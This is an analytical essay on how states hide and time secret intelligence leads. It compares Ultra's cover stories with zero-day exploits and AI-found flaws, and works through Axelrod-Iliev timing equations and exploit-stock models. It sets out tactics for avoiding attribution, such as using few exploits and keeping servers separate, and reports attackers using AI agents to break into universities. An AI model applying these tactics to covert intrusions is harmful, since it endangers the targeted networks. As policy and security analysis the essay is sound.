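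## Work out what using the lead gives away

When a state uses a hidden lead, it risks exposing the source of its information, the flaw it exploited, or its method of finding flaws. If it acts on stolen information, the target may wonder how the state knew, which was Britain's main worry about Germany. If it sends an exploit, the target may keep a copy and work out the flaw. If it uses many new exploits, outsiders may conclude that someone has a machine for finding them.

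### How the Allies covered for Ultra

The British often learned from decrypted messages when supply ships would leave Italy for North Africa and which route they would take. If bombers had just appeared over each convoy, the Germans and Italians would soon have asked how the British had found it. So the British first sent a reconnaissance aircraft to fly within sight of the ships. The crews reported it, which gave their commanders an ordinary explanation for the attack. The airmen did not know about the codebreaking. Other aircraft searched empty stretches of sea, because someone might have noticed if every flight had found a convoy.

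Some arithmetic helps explain why this worked. Suppose a German investigator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the Allies are reading naval messages. If they are, he expects them to attack 90 percent of the U-boats' meetings. If they depend on radar and luck, he expects them to attack 20 percent. Each attack therefore makes the odds that they are reading the messages 4.5 times what they were. After attacks on three meetings in a row, he should put the chance at 48 percent, and after four at 81 percent.

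A visible aircraft makes an attack weaker evidence that the Allies are reading the messages, because an attack is likely after a sighting whether or not they are. Leaving a target alone lowers the odds that they are. A meeting is only an eighth as likely to pass without an attack if the Allies are reading the messages (10 percent against 80), so one quiet meeting after three attacks would bring the chance that they are back down to 10 percent. The quiet meeting would reassure the investigator less if he suspected the Allies of holding back on purpose.

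Holding back did not always work. In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypts to hunt the supply ships Germany had sent out for the battleship *Bismarck*. The Admiralty decided to spare two of them, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, so that the losses would look less suspicious. British warships came across both by chance, and Germany lost them too. The German navy investigated and decided that Enigma was still secure.

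The British also limited who knew about Ultra. Early in the war they disguised its reports as the work of a spy code-named Boniface. Later, small teams called Special Liaison Units brought the most important intelligence to commanders in the field. An officer showed each message to the commander and a few others, then took it back and destroyed it. Commanders were not supposed to act on a message unless the enemy could plausibly explain their success some other way.

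A state that steals information by hacking can use similar cover. It can break in with a zero-day, steal passwords, and use them to return. An investigator who finds those logins may blame a careless employee. The CIA wrote code to obscure its role in its operations. Buchanan writes that WikiLeaks published some of that code in 2017, along with many of the agency's hacking tools.

A state with a hidden cyber lead would find it harder to limit who has the secret than wartime codebreakers did. A general could use an Ultra report without having a bombe, but a hacking team needs the exploit itself. An agency with a powerful AI model could keep the model in one place and give each team only the exploits it needs, so that a careless team could lose an exploit but not the model.

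### What a target can learn from an exploit

A German officer who obtained a British decrypt would have learned that Britain could read Enigma, but not how to read it himself. An exploit gives away more, because it has to include the input that triggers the flaw. A target that has recorded this input can send it to a test machine, watch where the program goes wrong, and identify the flaw. It can then report it to the software's maker, or adapt the exploit and use it on someone else.

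Attackers try to leave less evidence by encrypting an exploit on its way to the target and running later programs only in the computer's memory, where a restart erases them. But the flawed program still has to receive the exploit in a form it can process, so a target that monitors the program closely enough could capture it. An attack that combines four flaws may expose all four at once.

A hacking group called Buckeye, which security companies link to China, may have captured an exploit in this way. According to Symantec's 2019 report *Buckeye*, the group used a tool called Bemstour to attack a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. Bemstour installed a version of DoublePulsar, a hidden program that let the attackers run further code on the computer. DoublePulsar came from the Equation Group, which according to CBS News is the security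 industry's name for the NSA. The Shadow Brokers did not publish DoublePulsar until April 2017, so Buckeye had a version at least a year before the leak.

Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got the Equation Group's tools. The technical evidence best fitted the explanation that Buckeye built its own version from captured network traffic, possibly after watching an Equation Group attack. Symantec found less evidence that Buckeye had broken into a poorly secured Equation Group server or that an insider had passed it the tools.

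Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar differed from the leaked one and contained code for newer versions of Windows, which suggests that it did not come from that leak. The group also never used FuzzBunch, the program that managed the Equation Group's tools, so it had probably obtained only a few of them, as one would expect if it had observed an attack rather than stolen the whole collection.

Symantec was more definite in its press release, which Scoop published as *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*. The company called this the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown exploits from an attack on itself and using them on others. The report's caution seems better justified, and CERT-EU also described the tools' source as unknown in a memo on the case. Capture is the leading explanation, but nobody has confirmed it.

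Even if Buckeye did capture an exploit, it had to add something of its own. Bemstour used two Windows flaws. One, which two of the leaked NSA tools also used, let it corrupt the computer's memory. To take control that way, an attacker first had to learn how the memory was laid out. The NSA's tools and Bemstour used different flaws for this step, and Bemstour's was also a zero-day. A rival that captures an attack's traffic may therefore get only part of the attack, but a skilled rival can supply the rest.

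Microsoft patched the memory-corruption flaw in March 2017. Symantec reported the other flaw in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it in March 2019. By then, attackers had also used Bemstour in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. Buckeye seemed to stop work in mid-2017, but someone kept using the tool for at least another year, so the group may have passed it on. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News it was surprising that the attackers had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing.

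One target may have captured an NSA exploit, while victims in several countries failed to notice Buckeye's version for more than two years. Whether a target can take an exploit apart depends heavily on who the target is. A rival intelligence service is much more likely to manage it than a university, and rival services are also the kind of target a state most wants to spy on.

A rival that captures an exploit may also keep quiet about it. If Buckeye learned of the memory-corruption flaw from an NSA attack, it had no reason to tell Microsoft. The NSA could have kept using the flaw for another year, believing that nobody else had it.

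### Five years of ETERNALBLUE

ETERNALBLUE, another exploit in the Shadow Brokers' leak, attacked the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. A hacker who had already broken into a network could use the exploit to take over other machines quickly. One NSA employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". The agency reportedly used it in secret for five years, about as long as Britain read Enigma during the war.

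The NSA knew what could happen if a target noticed ETERNALBLUE. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* quotes a former employee who feared that a target would turn the exploit against the United States: "The entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable." As far as anyone knows, that did not happen. The NSA lost ETERNALBLUE because the Shadow Brokers got hold of its tools.

Buchanan writes that somebody, probably the NSA, then warned Microsoft, which issued a patch. A month later, hackers used a reworked version of the exploit to infect hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers. The infections forced shutdowns across Britain's National Health Service.

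ETERNALBLUE is the best evidence that a state can use a powerful software exploit for years without giving it away. But one exploit is weak evidence of how often this works. A rival could also have secretly captured it, as Buckeye may have done with a related tool, and outsiders would still count all five years of use as a success.

The leak could have happened even if the NSA had used ETERNALBLUE much less. Using an exploit less lowers the chance that a target captures it, but doesn't protect the server where the agency keeps its tools. For an AI leader, the equivalent loss would be the theft of its model.

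### What investigators can infer about AI

A target that finds an exploit may still not realise that an AI model produced it. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several criminal groups had planned to use it in a mass attack. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

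The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular tool for administering computers over the web. The attacker still needed a valid username and password. The flaw came from an exception a developer had written into the tool, which made it trust some requests it should have checked.

The researchers were highly confident that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script was full of tutorial-style comments, one of which gave the flaw a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The script also had detailed help menus and the tidy layout of a textbook example.

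The type of flaw also fitted. Fuzzing and other automated tools look mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of data, but this program neither crashed nor handled data unsafely. It ran as written, but its code contradicted the purpose of the security check. Google's researchers think language models are good at spotting such contradictions because the models can infer what the developer intended.

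These clues would not expose a careful state. An attacker can delete the comments or convert the script into a form that leaves them out. People also find mistakes in a program's logic, so the type of flaw alone proves little. The researchers did not believe the criminals had used Google's own model, Gemini, but they did not name the model responsible. They could tell that AI was probably involved, but that is not enough to detect a secret model better than everyone else's.

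The criminals also had less reason to hide than a state that only wants information and never has to tell the victim. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, explained in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that extortionists have to contact their victims, which makes it hard to keep using a zero-day for long. Their best option is to attack many targets quickly.

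In another case, investigators learned about the AI because the attacker left a server unprotected. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that Amazon found the server on 10 September. It was running Cairn, an open-source system in which several AI agents work together to break into computers. It also held the attacker's instructions, in Chinese, and a record of what the agents had done. The attacker had given the agents the addresses of machines at universities in East Asia and told them to gain access.

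Most of their attempts failed, including one that lasted 16 hours and involved 148 actions. In the successful one, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in a program for analysing medical images. The flaw, known as a path traversal, gave access to files outside the folder the program was supposed to use. The attacker then used it to enter a second university.

Path traversal is a familiar mistake, and a university that found only the exploit could easily have assumed that a person wrote it. Amazon knew about the agents because it could read their instructions. Amazon told the program's maintainers about the flaw, and they fixed it. The attacker lost one flaw but could still use Cairn to look for others.

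### How many exploits would reveal the model

A state with an AI model that finds hundreds of software flaws can hide the model by exploiting only a few of them. A victim that discovers one exploit has evidence of only one flaw, which skilled people might have found without AI. Britain could not protect Ultra in the same way, because clear proof that it had read even one day's messages would have cast doubt on the security of every network that used Enigma.

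Using many exploits at once is riskier than using one. The number of zero-days in Stuxnet suggested an attacker with a state's resources, even before anyone knew which state. An attacker with an AI lead can avoid that by using one exploit per target and different servers and implants for each operation, so that investigators have trouble connecting the operations.

Investigators could still notice a rise in the total number of zero-days caught in use. Google's yearly count had not gone above 100 for several years. Suppose a state starts using 50 new zero-days a year, and defenders catch one in ten within the year. The five extra catches would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation. Using 500 would add 50 to the count and probably bring it well above 100.

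A much smaller number could stand out if the targets were unusual. Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*, reports that 43 of the 90 zero-days Google counted in 2025 were in products for businesses and other large organisations. Five more in such products would attract little attention, but five in the control systems of one country's power stations would probably be noticed.

By late 2026, a surge in newly discovered or exploited software flaws would no longer point clearly to one secret model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and what types they discover. Criminals, spies and security researchers were all using AI, so a leader could hide among them more easily than a few years earlier.

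Rivals can also learn that very capable models exist from public announcements, rather than having to infer it from attacks. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), Anthropic announced in October 2026 that an unreleased model had combined flaws into five working attacks on major browsers and operating systems. A state might hide that it has such a model, how much better its model is, or what it is doing with it, but it could hardly hide that such models are possible. Germany, by contrast, never established that anyone could read Enigma as routinely as Bletchley Park did.

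### What a target can do with a rumour

Reading a message does not give the target a copy of the codebreaking method, but NSA documents quoted by Buchanan describe the agency's ability to break encryption as "very fragile". An adversary who learns which systems the NSA can break can avoid them without knowing how the agency does it.

Germany could have protected itself without understanding how the bombe worked. A reliable report that Britain was reading Enigma would have been enough reason to replace the machine.

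A rumour about an AI model is less useful to the target. Suppose China learns that the United States has a model that can find serious flaws in almost any program. China can't stop using software, and it can't learn from the rumour which programs to repair. It can install patches faster, disconnect its most sensitive computers from the internet and search its own code for flaws, but AI companies' announcements already give every government good reason to do those things.

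A more specific rumour would do more harm. If China learned that the Americans had a way into a particular router, it could replace the router without seeing the exploit. Buchanan quotes Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, making the same point about hacking in general: "If you know much about it, cyber is very easy to defend against."

A state can also lose a codebreaking advantage without rumours or visible use. The NSA put a back door (a deliberate hidden weakness) into Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. In 2008 somebody, probably the NSA, changed the code in Juniper's network equipment so that the back door would work there. Anyone who knew certain secret numbers could then decrypt traffic the equipment was supposed to protect.

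Four years later, someone else altered the code and substituted their own numbers. Buchanan thinks this was quite likely a foreign intelligence service. The cryptographer Matthew Green compared it to changing the lock on a door somebody else had built. The weakness was in the equipment's own code, so the newcomer could find it without catching the NSA reading anything.

Using an exploit is therefore more likely to expose the flaw it relies on than acting on decrypted messages is to expose a codebreaking method, but it is less likely to expose the AI model that found the flaw. A patient state could probably spy for years with a few exploits at a time and never give its victims good evidence that it had an exceptional model. To do this, it would have to behave much like an ordinary intelligence agency. It could choose better targets and replace lost exploits more easily, but most of the flaws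 the model found would go unused. To disable hundreds of networks in the first days of a war, it would have to use much of its stock of exploits at once, giving every victim a chance to capture some of them.

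## Combine the estimates into a lifetime and a time to act

A state with a secret way into a rival's computers can use it now or save it for a crisis. Using it may expose it, but if the state waits, someone else may find the flaw and get it patched. In *The rational timing of surprise*, Robert Axelrod (1979) studied this choice for any means of surprise that an opponent may discover once it is used, such as double agents, spies, new weapons and broken codes. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) adapted the analysis to hacking in *Timing of cyber conflict*. A state faces the same choice with a broken cipher as with a software flaw, so we can compare them using one equation.

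### The equation

The model runs in periods, such as years. At the start of each year, the state learns the current stakes, *s*, meaning how much it would gain by using its capability now. It knows only how likely each level of stakes is for the next year. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die, so that stakes of 1 through 6 are equally likely.

Persistence, *P*, is the probability that the capability will still work next year if the state does not use it. Stealth, *S*, is the probability that it will still work next year if the state does use it. The discount factor, *w*, reduces the value of later gains. At *w* = 0.9, a dollar received next year is worth 90 cents today.

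The state chooses a threshold, *T*, and acts whenever the stakes are at least that high. *G*(*T*) is its average gain when it acts. With a threshold of 5, it acts only on a 5 or a 6, so it acts a third of the time and *G*(5) is 5.5. With a lower threshold, it would act more often, but its average gain would be smaller.

Let *V* be the value of a capability that still works. If the state acts, it receives *G*(*T*) now and keeps a future worth *wSV*. If it waits, it receives nothing now and keeps a future worth *wPV*. Weighting the two by how often they happen gives

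V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

Collecting the terms that contain *V* on one side and dividing gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The state can calculate this for each threshold and choose the one with the highest value. It can also find the best threshold from what it loses by acting. Each use replaces a future worth *wPV* with one worth *wSV*, a loss of *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, so the state should act when the stakes are at least that large.

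### A cipher and two flaws

The table applies the equation to three imaginary capabilities, with *w* = 0.9 and stakes from the die. The last six columns give the value of each capability at each threshold.

| Capability | P | S | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken cipher | 0.95 | 0.90 | 18.42 | 18.26 | 17.14 | 14.93 | 11.46 | 6.56 |
| Hard-to-find flaw | 0.94 | 0.40 | 5.47 | 5.96 | 6.28 | 6.30 | 5.80 | 4.26 |
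| Easy-to-find flaw | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4.52 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 3.77 | 2.93 | 1.70 |

These inputs are only loosely tied to evidence. The hard-to-find flaw's persistence is based on the RAND study, in which exploit developers lost 5.7 percent of their flaws in a typical year. Its stealth of 0.40 is about what a constant risk of exposure would give if each use stayed hidden for an average of 393 days, as the BRICKSTORM implant did. The easy-to-find flaw's persistence is based on a guess that flaws public AI models can find may disappear at 50 percent a year. The cipher's numbers are also a guess, and they imply a 59 percent chance that a source in constant use lasts five years, roughly as long as Britain read Enigma in the war.

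The cipher is worth 18.4, and the state should use it at every opportunity. Each use carries an expected loss of only 0.8 (0.045 × 18.4), which is less than the lowest possible stake. This assumes the codebreakers' side hides the source of its information as carefully as the Allies did. If careless use lowered stealth to 0.50, the cipher's value would fall to 7.2, and the state should not use it for stakes below 3.

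The hard-to-find flaw is worth 6.3. It would probably last for years if the state never used it, but using it once is more likely than not to end it. Each use means giving up 3.06 in value, so the state should wait for stakes of at least 4. A threshold of 3 gives almost the same value.

The easy-to-find flaw is worth 4.5. Its chance of surviving a year is 25 percent if the state uses it and only 50 percent if the state does nothing, so each use gives up only 1.02 in expected future value. Strictly, the state should skip a stake of 1, which is slightly less than that loss, but acting every time gives the same value to two decimal places.

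So the state should use both the cipher and the easy-to-find flaw at almost every opportunity, since using the cipher is fairly safe and saving the flaw is risky.

By the same numbers, the cipher would be available for an average of ten years in constant use, counting the first year. If the state used the hard-to-find flaw only at stakes of 4 or more, it would have a 33 percent chance of losing it each year, so the flaw would last an average of three years and be used once or twice. Using it every year would cut the average to 1.7 years. The easy-to-find flaw would last about 1.4 years even if the state didn't use it at the lowest stakes.

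### What happens as more people search

Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that a growing market for zero-days would lower persistence, because more people would be looking for the same flaws. States would then use the flaws they hold sooner and at lower stakes. In a table where stealth is always half of persistence, the best stakes threshold for using a flaw falls from 4, when an unused flaw is certain to last the year, to 1, when it has a 40 percent chance of lasting that long.

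They thought persistence was close to 1 at the time, because people had independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in Chrome and Firefox over three years. Herr and colleagues later found much higher rediscovery rates for both browsers, and AI has since brought in many more searchers.

AI also makes a partial leak more dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a blogger whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw. The blogger could have used it well before the public patch. A hard-to-find flaw can therefore become easy to find once somebody mentions which part of a program to look at.

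If persistence falls in this way, a state has less reason to save flaws for a war and more reason to use them for everyday spying. It may also use them to prepare for a war. An intruder's access can outlast the patch, so breaking into a chosen machine now may give the state a better chance of keeping access than holding the flaw in reserve. If so, *S* is greater than *P* in the equation, the loss from acting is negative, and the state should break in at once, even when the stakes are low. But it gains lasting access only to the machines it has entered.

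### Rare events with very high stakes

The stakes between states usually vary much more than the throws of a die, because a war matters far more than an ordinary year of spying. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the six equally likely stakes to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

Recomputing the three cases with those stakes raises every threshold. The state should now use the cipher and the easy-to-find flaw at stakes of 4 or more, and save the hard-to-find flaw for stakes of 16 or more. A state with hard-to-find flaws would therefore leave them unused in most years. Axelrod and Iliev warn potential victims not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be waiting for something more important.

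Axelrod and Iliev's example of a state that should have waited involves trade rather than hacking. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 percent of world exports of rare earths, materials that electronics makers need, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that it could not use the same threat again. China's control of the market could have lasted for years without the export halt, so Axelrod and Iliev argue that China used up a very persistent advantage on a fairly small dispute.

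The stakes hardly change from year to year for criminals who sell stolen card numbers, so they have no reason to wait. Their best policy is to use an exploit as soon as possible and for as long as it works.

### From one flaw to a stock

An AI leader would hold many flaws and keep finding more. Suppose it finds 100 a month and loses 10 percent of its stock each month to patches, rivals or its own use. The stock grows until monthly losses equal new finds, which happens at 1,000 flaws, because 10 percent of 1,000 is 100. If the leader lost 50 percent a month, the stock would level off at 200. In general, the stock a state can sustain is the number of flaws it finds each month divided by the share it loses each month.

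A loss of 10 percent a month is severe, since only 28 percent of the flaws would survive a year. If only 6 percent were lost each year, as with the hard-to-find flaw, finding the same 100 flaws a month would eventually sustain a stock of about 19,000.

If the leader stopped finding flaws, a stock of 1,000 that lost 10 percent a month would halve in under seven months and fall to about 280 after a year. The stock of 200, losing half each month, would fall to about three after six months.

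Bletchley Park's lead lasted because Germany did not realise how much the codebreakers could read. A software lead can survive the discovery of many individual flaws, but its holder has to keep finding new ones. An intelligence agency that relied on a private company's AI model to find them could therefore lose much of its advantage within a year of the company withdrawing access, even if no target ever noticed an intrusion.

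### Whether the leader can keep finding flaws

The 100 new flaws a month also depend on a supply of undiscovered ones. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a mathematical model of AI-driven discovery, treats the undiscovered flaws in a system as a pool. New code, updates and configuration mistakes add to it. Searchers remove some flaws by finding them, and programmers unknowingly remove others when they rewrite or retire software. If nothing adds to the pool, it eventually runs out.

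In this model, searchers find a share of the remaining flaws each month, so a better AI model produces a burst of discoveries followed by a decline. Suppose there are 10,000 undiscovered flaws, programmers add 100 a month, and all searchers together find 1 percent of them a month, so the total stays the same. If AI raises the share to 10 percent, searchers will find 1,000 flaws in the first month, about 350 a month after a year, and eventually 100 a month again. In the long run, all the searchers together cannot find flaws faster than programmers create them. A leader could keep finding 100 a month only if it found nearly all of them before anyone else.

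How quickly the leader loses its flaws depends on how long defenders take to discover them and then to patch them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a model of attackers and defenders who both speed up with AI, identifies the slower of these two steps as the bottleneck, so speeding up the other may achieve little. Suppose a flaw in the leader's stock lasts eight months on average before a defender finds it and another two before the target has the patch. If the leader finds 100 flaws a month and each lasts ten months on average, it has a stock of 1,000. Halving the patching time would reduce the stock only to 900, but halving the discovery time would reduce it to 600.

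A leader that expects to keep its AI model may not need a large stock of exploits. *A Two-Period Game Theoretic Model of Zero-Day Attacks with Stockpiling* (2020) considers an attacker that can make exploits to use immediately or store for later. Storing one is worthwhile only if the cost of making exploits will rise enough to offset discounting and any change in the stored exploit's value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 50 percent chance that a stored exploit still works after a year, making a new one next year would have to cost at least 2.2 times as much. AI has been making exploits cheaper, so storing easy-to-find flaws makes sense mainly for a state that may need hundreds of them at once, such as at the start of a war.

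### Objections to the model

Eerke Boiten, a computer scientist at the University of Kent, objected that users of the model have to guess probabilities and measure things nobody can measure, such as the effect of an attack. Axelrod and Iliev never put numbers into the equation in their own case studies. Boiten still thought it useful to discuss whether persistence or stealth was going up or down.

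In The Conversation's *New cyber attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet*, Boiten added that Stuxnet relied on four flaws and would have failed if Iran had fixed any one of them, which the model ignores. The article also quotes Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, who thought the model fitted past attacks well. That fit is weak support for the model, because Axelrod and Iliev already knew when the attacks had happened and estimated stealth, persistence and stakes without measuring them.

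The equation can handle Boiten's example if *P* describes the whole attack. Axelrod and Iliev reasoned that Stuxnet probably had low persistence because it needed four zero-days. If each of four flaws has a 94 percent chance of lasting a year, and the chances are independent, the whole attack has a 78 percent chance of lasting that long. With stealth still at 0.40, the best threshold falls from 4 to 2.

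In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin objected that "stakes" is too vague a term and that politicians may treat every situation as high-stakes. They also pointed out that next year's stakes usually depend on this year's, so a government that sees a crisis building can predict them better than it could predict the roll of a die. Their most important objection is that the model leaves out losses after discovery, such as the harm to US-German relations when Germany learned of the alleged bugging of Chancellor Merkel's phone.

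In their own version, the state chooses a date to act. It then collects a gain in each period while its capability stays hidden, and suffers a loss in each period after the target discovers it. If the gains and losses stay constant, the state should act immediately or never. Acting is worthwhile only if the gain per period is more than *w*(1 − *S*)/(1 − *w*) times the loss per period. With *w* = 0.9, the gain would have to exceed 5.4 times the loss for the hard-to-find flaw, but only 0.9 times the loss for the cipher. Lasting diplomatic damage therefore counts much more heavily against using a flaw whose use the target will probably notice.

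Paulson and Griffin's equation wrongly multiplies only the first period's gain by the chance that the capability survived until the state used it. Later gains count in full, even if someone patched the flaw before the state acted. This probably explains an odd result in their simulations of Chinese espionage. When they cut persistence from 0.8 to 0.2, the share of runs in which the latest possible date was best rose from 24 to 35 percent, although a capability that is likely to disappear should give its owner less reason to wait. Their "now or never" rule still holds under the corrected equation when gains and losses are constant.

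The two models also differ on uncertainty. Axelrod and Iliev find that rare, very high stakes favour waiting. Paulson and Griffin let the gains rise and fall at random, and in their main experiment early use was best more often when the swings were larger. But they picked the best date in each run after seeing how the gains had turned out, which a government cannot do.

Both models leave out the rival's response. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models a game of many rounds in which neither side knows whether the other has found the same flaw. A player can also learn of the flaw by capturing an attack or studying a patch. The paper finds cases in which both sides do best by disclosing the flaw, whereas earlier work had concluded that at least one side should always attack. In other cases, a player should disclose the flaw, patch its own computers and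 then attack those who are slower to update. A state that patches faster than its rivals can therefore gain from a flaw without keeping it secret.

### What survives different numbers

The exact thresholds change easily with the inputs. Using the RAND study's figure for newly found exploits, a loss of 13.5 percent a year, would lower the hard-to-find flaw's best threshold from 4 to 3 and its value from 6.3 to 6.0. Changing the stakes moved every threshold. Stealth and persistence also vary from target to target. The article *A Matter of Time* argues that technical features only partly explain how long cyberweapons remain useful.

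The ranking of the three capabilities is much more robust. Raising *P* or *S* increases the value at every threshold, for any set of positive stakes. So the cipher is worth more than the hard-to-find flaw, which is worth more than the easy one, as long as their probabilities stay in the same order. The cipher would lose most of its advantage if the people reading it gave themselves away as often as hackers do.

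The average size of the stock is also robust, but the stock can still fall far below that average. Suppose that instead of losing 10 percent of its flaws every month, the leader has a 10 percent chance each month of losing its whole stock, perhaps because a supplier searched all its code with an equally good model. The leader still finds 100 flaws a month, and its stock still averages 1,000 in the long run. But it would have 300 flaws or fewer in 27 percent of months, and a war could start in one of those months.

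Such an event would probably also slow the search, because the supplier would have removed flaws that the leader had not yet found. Suppose a leader with 1,000 flaws starts losing half its stock and finding only 20 new flaws each month. It would have 160 after three months and eventually level off at 40, even if it had never used a flaw.

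## Check for the cases where the precedent applies

AI models have become very good at both mathematics and finding software flaws, and encryption depends on mathematics. Someone who finds a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method can copy messages in transit and decrypt them on their own premises, as Bletchley Park did. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found such weaknesses, and the companies and the American government kept them secret for months.

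### Encryption with elliptic curves

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers often agree on a secret key with a Diffie-Hellman exchange that uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. The browser picks a secret number *a*, adds a published point *G* to itself *a* times, and sends the result, *aG*. The bank picks its own secret number *b* and sends *bG*. Each side can now compute *abG* and derive the key from it. An eavesdropper sees *G*, *aG* and *bG*, but would need *a* or *b* to compute *abG*.

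Computers can calculate *aG* quickly even when *a* has 70 digits. Finding *a* from *aG* is called the discrete logarithm problem. On the common 256-bit curves, the best publicly known method for an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a million billion steps a second, a computing centre would need about ten million billion years.

Websites and software makers also use these curves for digital signatures, which prove that a browser has reached the real bank or that an update is genuine. RSA, the prime-number method that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found in 1977, can do both jobs. A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, so governments were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, before the AI companies found anything.

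### From private reports to a public warning

VandeHei traces the affair to private conversations in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They might have needed that computing power to run an attack they already had or to find a better one.

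Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused this work at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had held off since October. Google's research nearly stopped in November. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a 30 November news report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

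On 2 December, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the codebreaking agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA) jointly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The NSA also told operators of national security systems, which include the networks that hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, urged everyone else to do the same.

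In their own account on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had "separately found" the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, so there was no programming mistake to patch. The companies said they had promptly told the government, but did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

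Many people confused these discoveries with research that Anthropic had published on 30 November, in which a Claude model found a new theoretical attack on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The post-quantum standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, rely on these problems being hard. The attack would require a quantum computer. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers thought it would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic and OpenAI said the secret weaknesses were unrelated to this work and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

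### How serious the weaknesses are

Officials described the danger differently. The three American agencies said jointly that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate announcement the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, alongside the prospect of quantum computers, "a significant threat". Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's NCSC, also saw no immediate threat but called the discovery "new" and "valid", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

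All of these assessments could be right if an attack is possible but takes a great deal of computing. Suppose the weakness cuts the work of finding one secret number from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁷⁰. The computing centre could then find one in about two weeks, or about 27 a year. Each web connection normally uses new secret numbers, so each success would expose only one connection unless the attacker could reuse much of the work. Bletchley Park got far more from an Enigma key, which let it read much of a network's traffic for the day. An attack this slow could still be a serious threat to the roughly 27 targets chosen each year, though not a widespread one.

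None of the official statements identifies the affected algorithm. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods it does not approve for government use. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency did not describe any of these methods as broken or weakened. The NSA suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

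Outsiders tried to infer the answer from the guidance. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA and a larger curve might be safe for now. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected other clues, including that Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

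Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that RSA was affected as well. He then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). A weakness in 256-bit curves fits the guidance best, but this is an inference.

### Messages that someone has already copied

The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they could. A spy could do this to the bank connection by recording *aG*, *bG* and the encrypted messages that follow. If the spy learns years later how to find *a*, they can calculate *abG*, derive the key and read everything they recorded. The spy doesn't have to send anything to the browser or the bank, so neither computer holds any trace of the decryption, which makes the spy as hard to detect as Bletchley Park was.

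American codebreakers exploited old messages this way in the Venona project. During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence encrypted telegrams with one-time pads, lists of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if nobody uses a page twice. But the Soviet manufacturer had duplicated some pages. The Americans kept copies of the telegrams, began reading parts of them in 1946, and continued until 1980. Soviet agents learned of the project in the 1940s, but Moscow could not protect the telegrams that the Americans already had.

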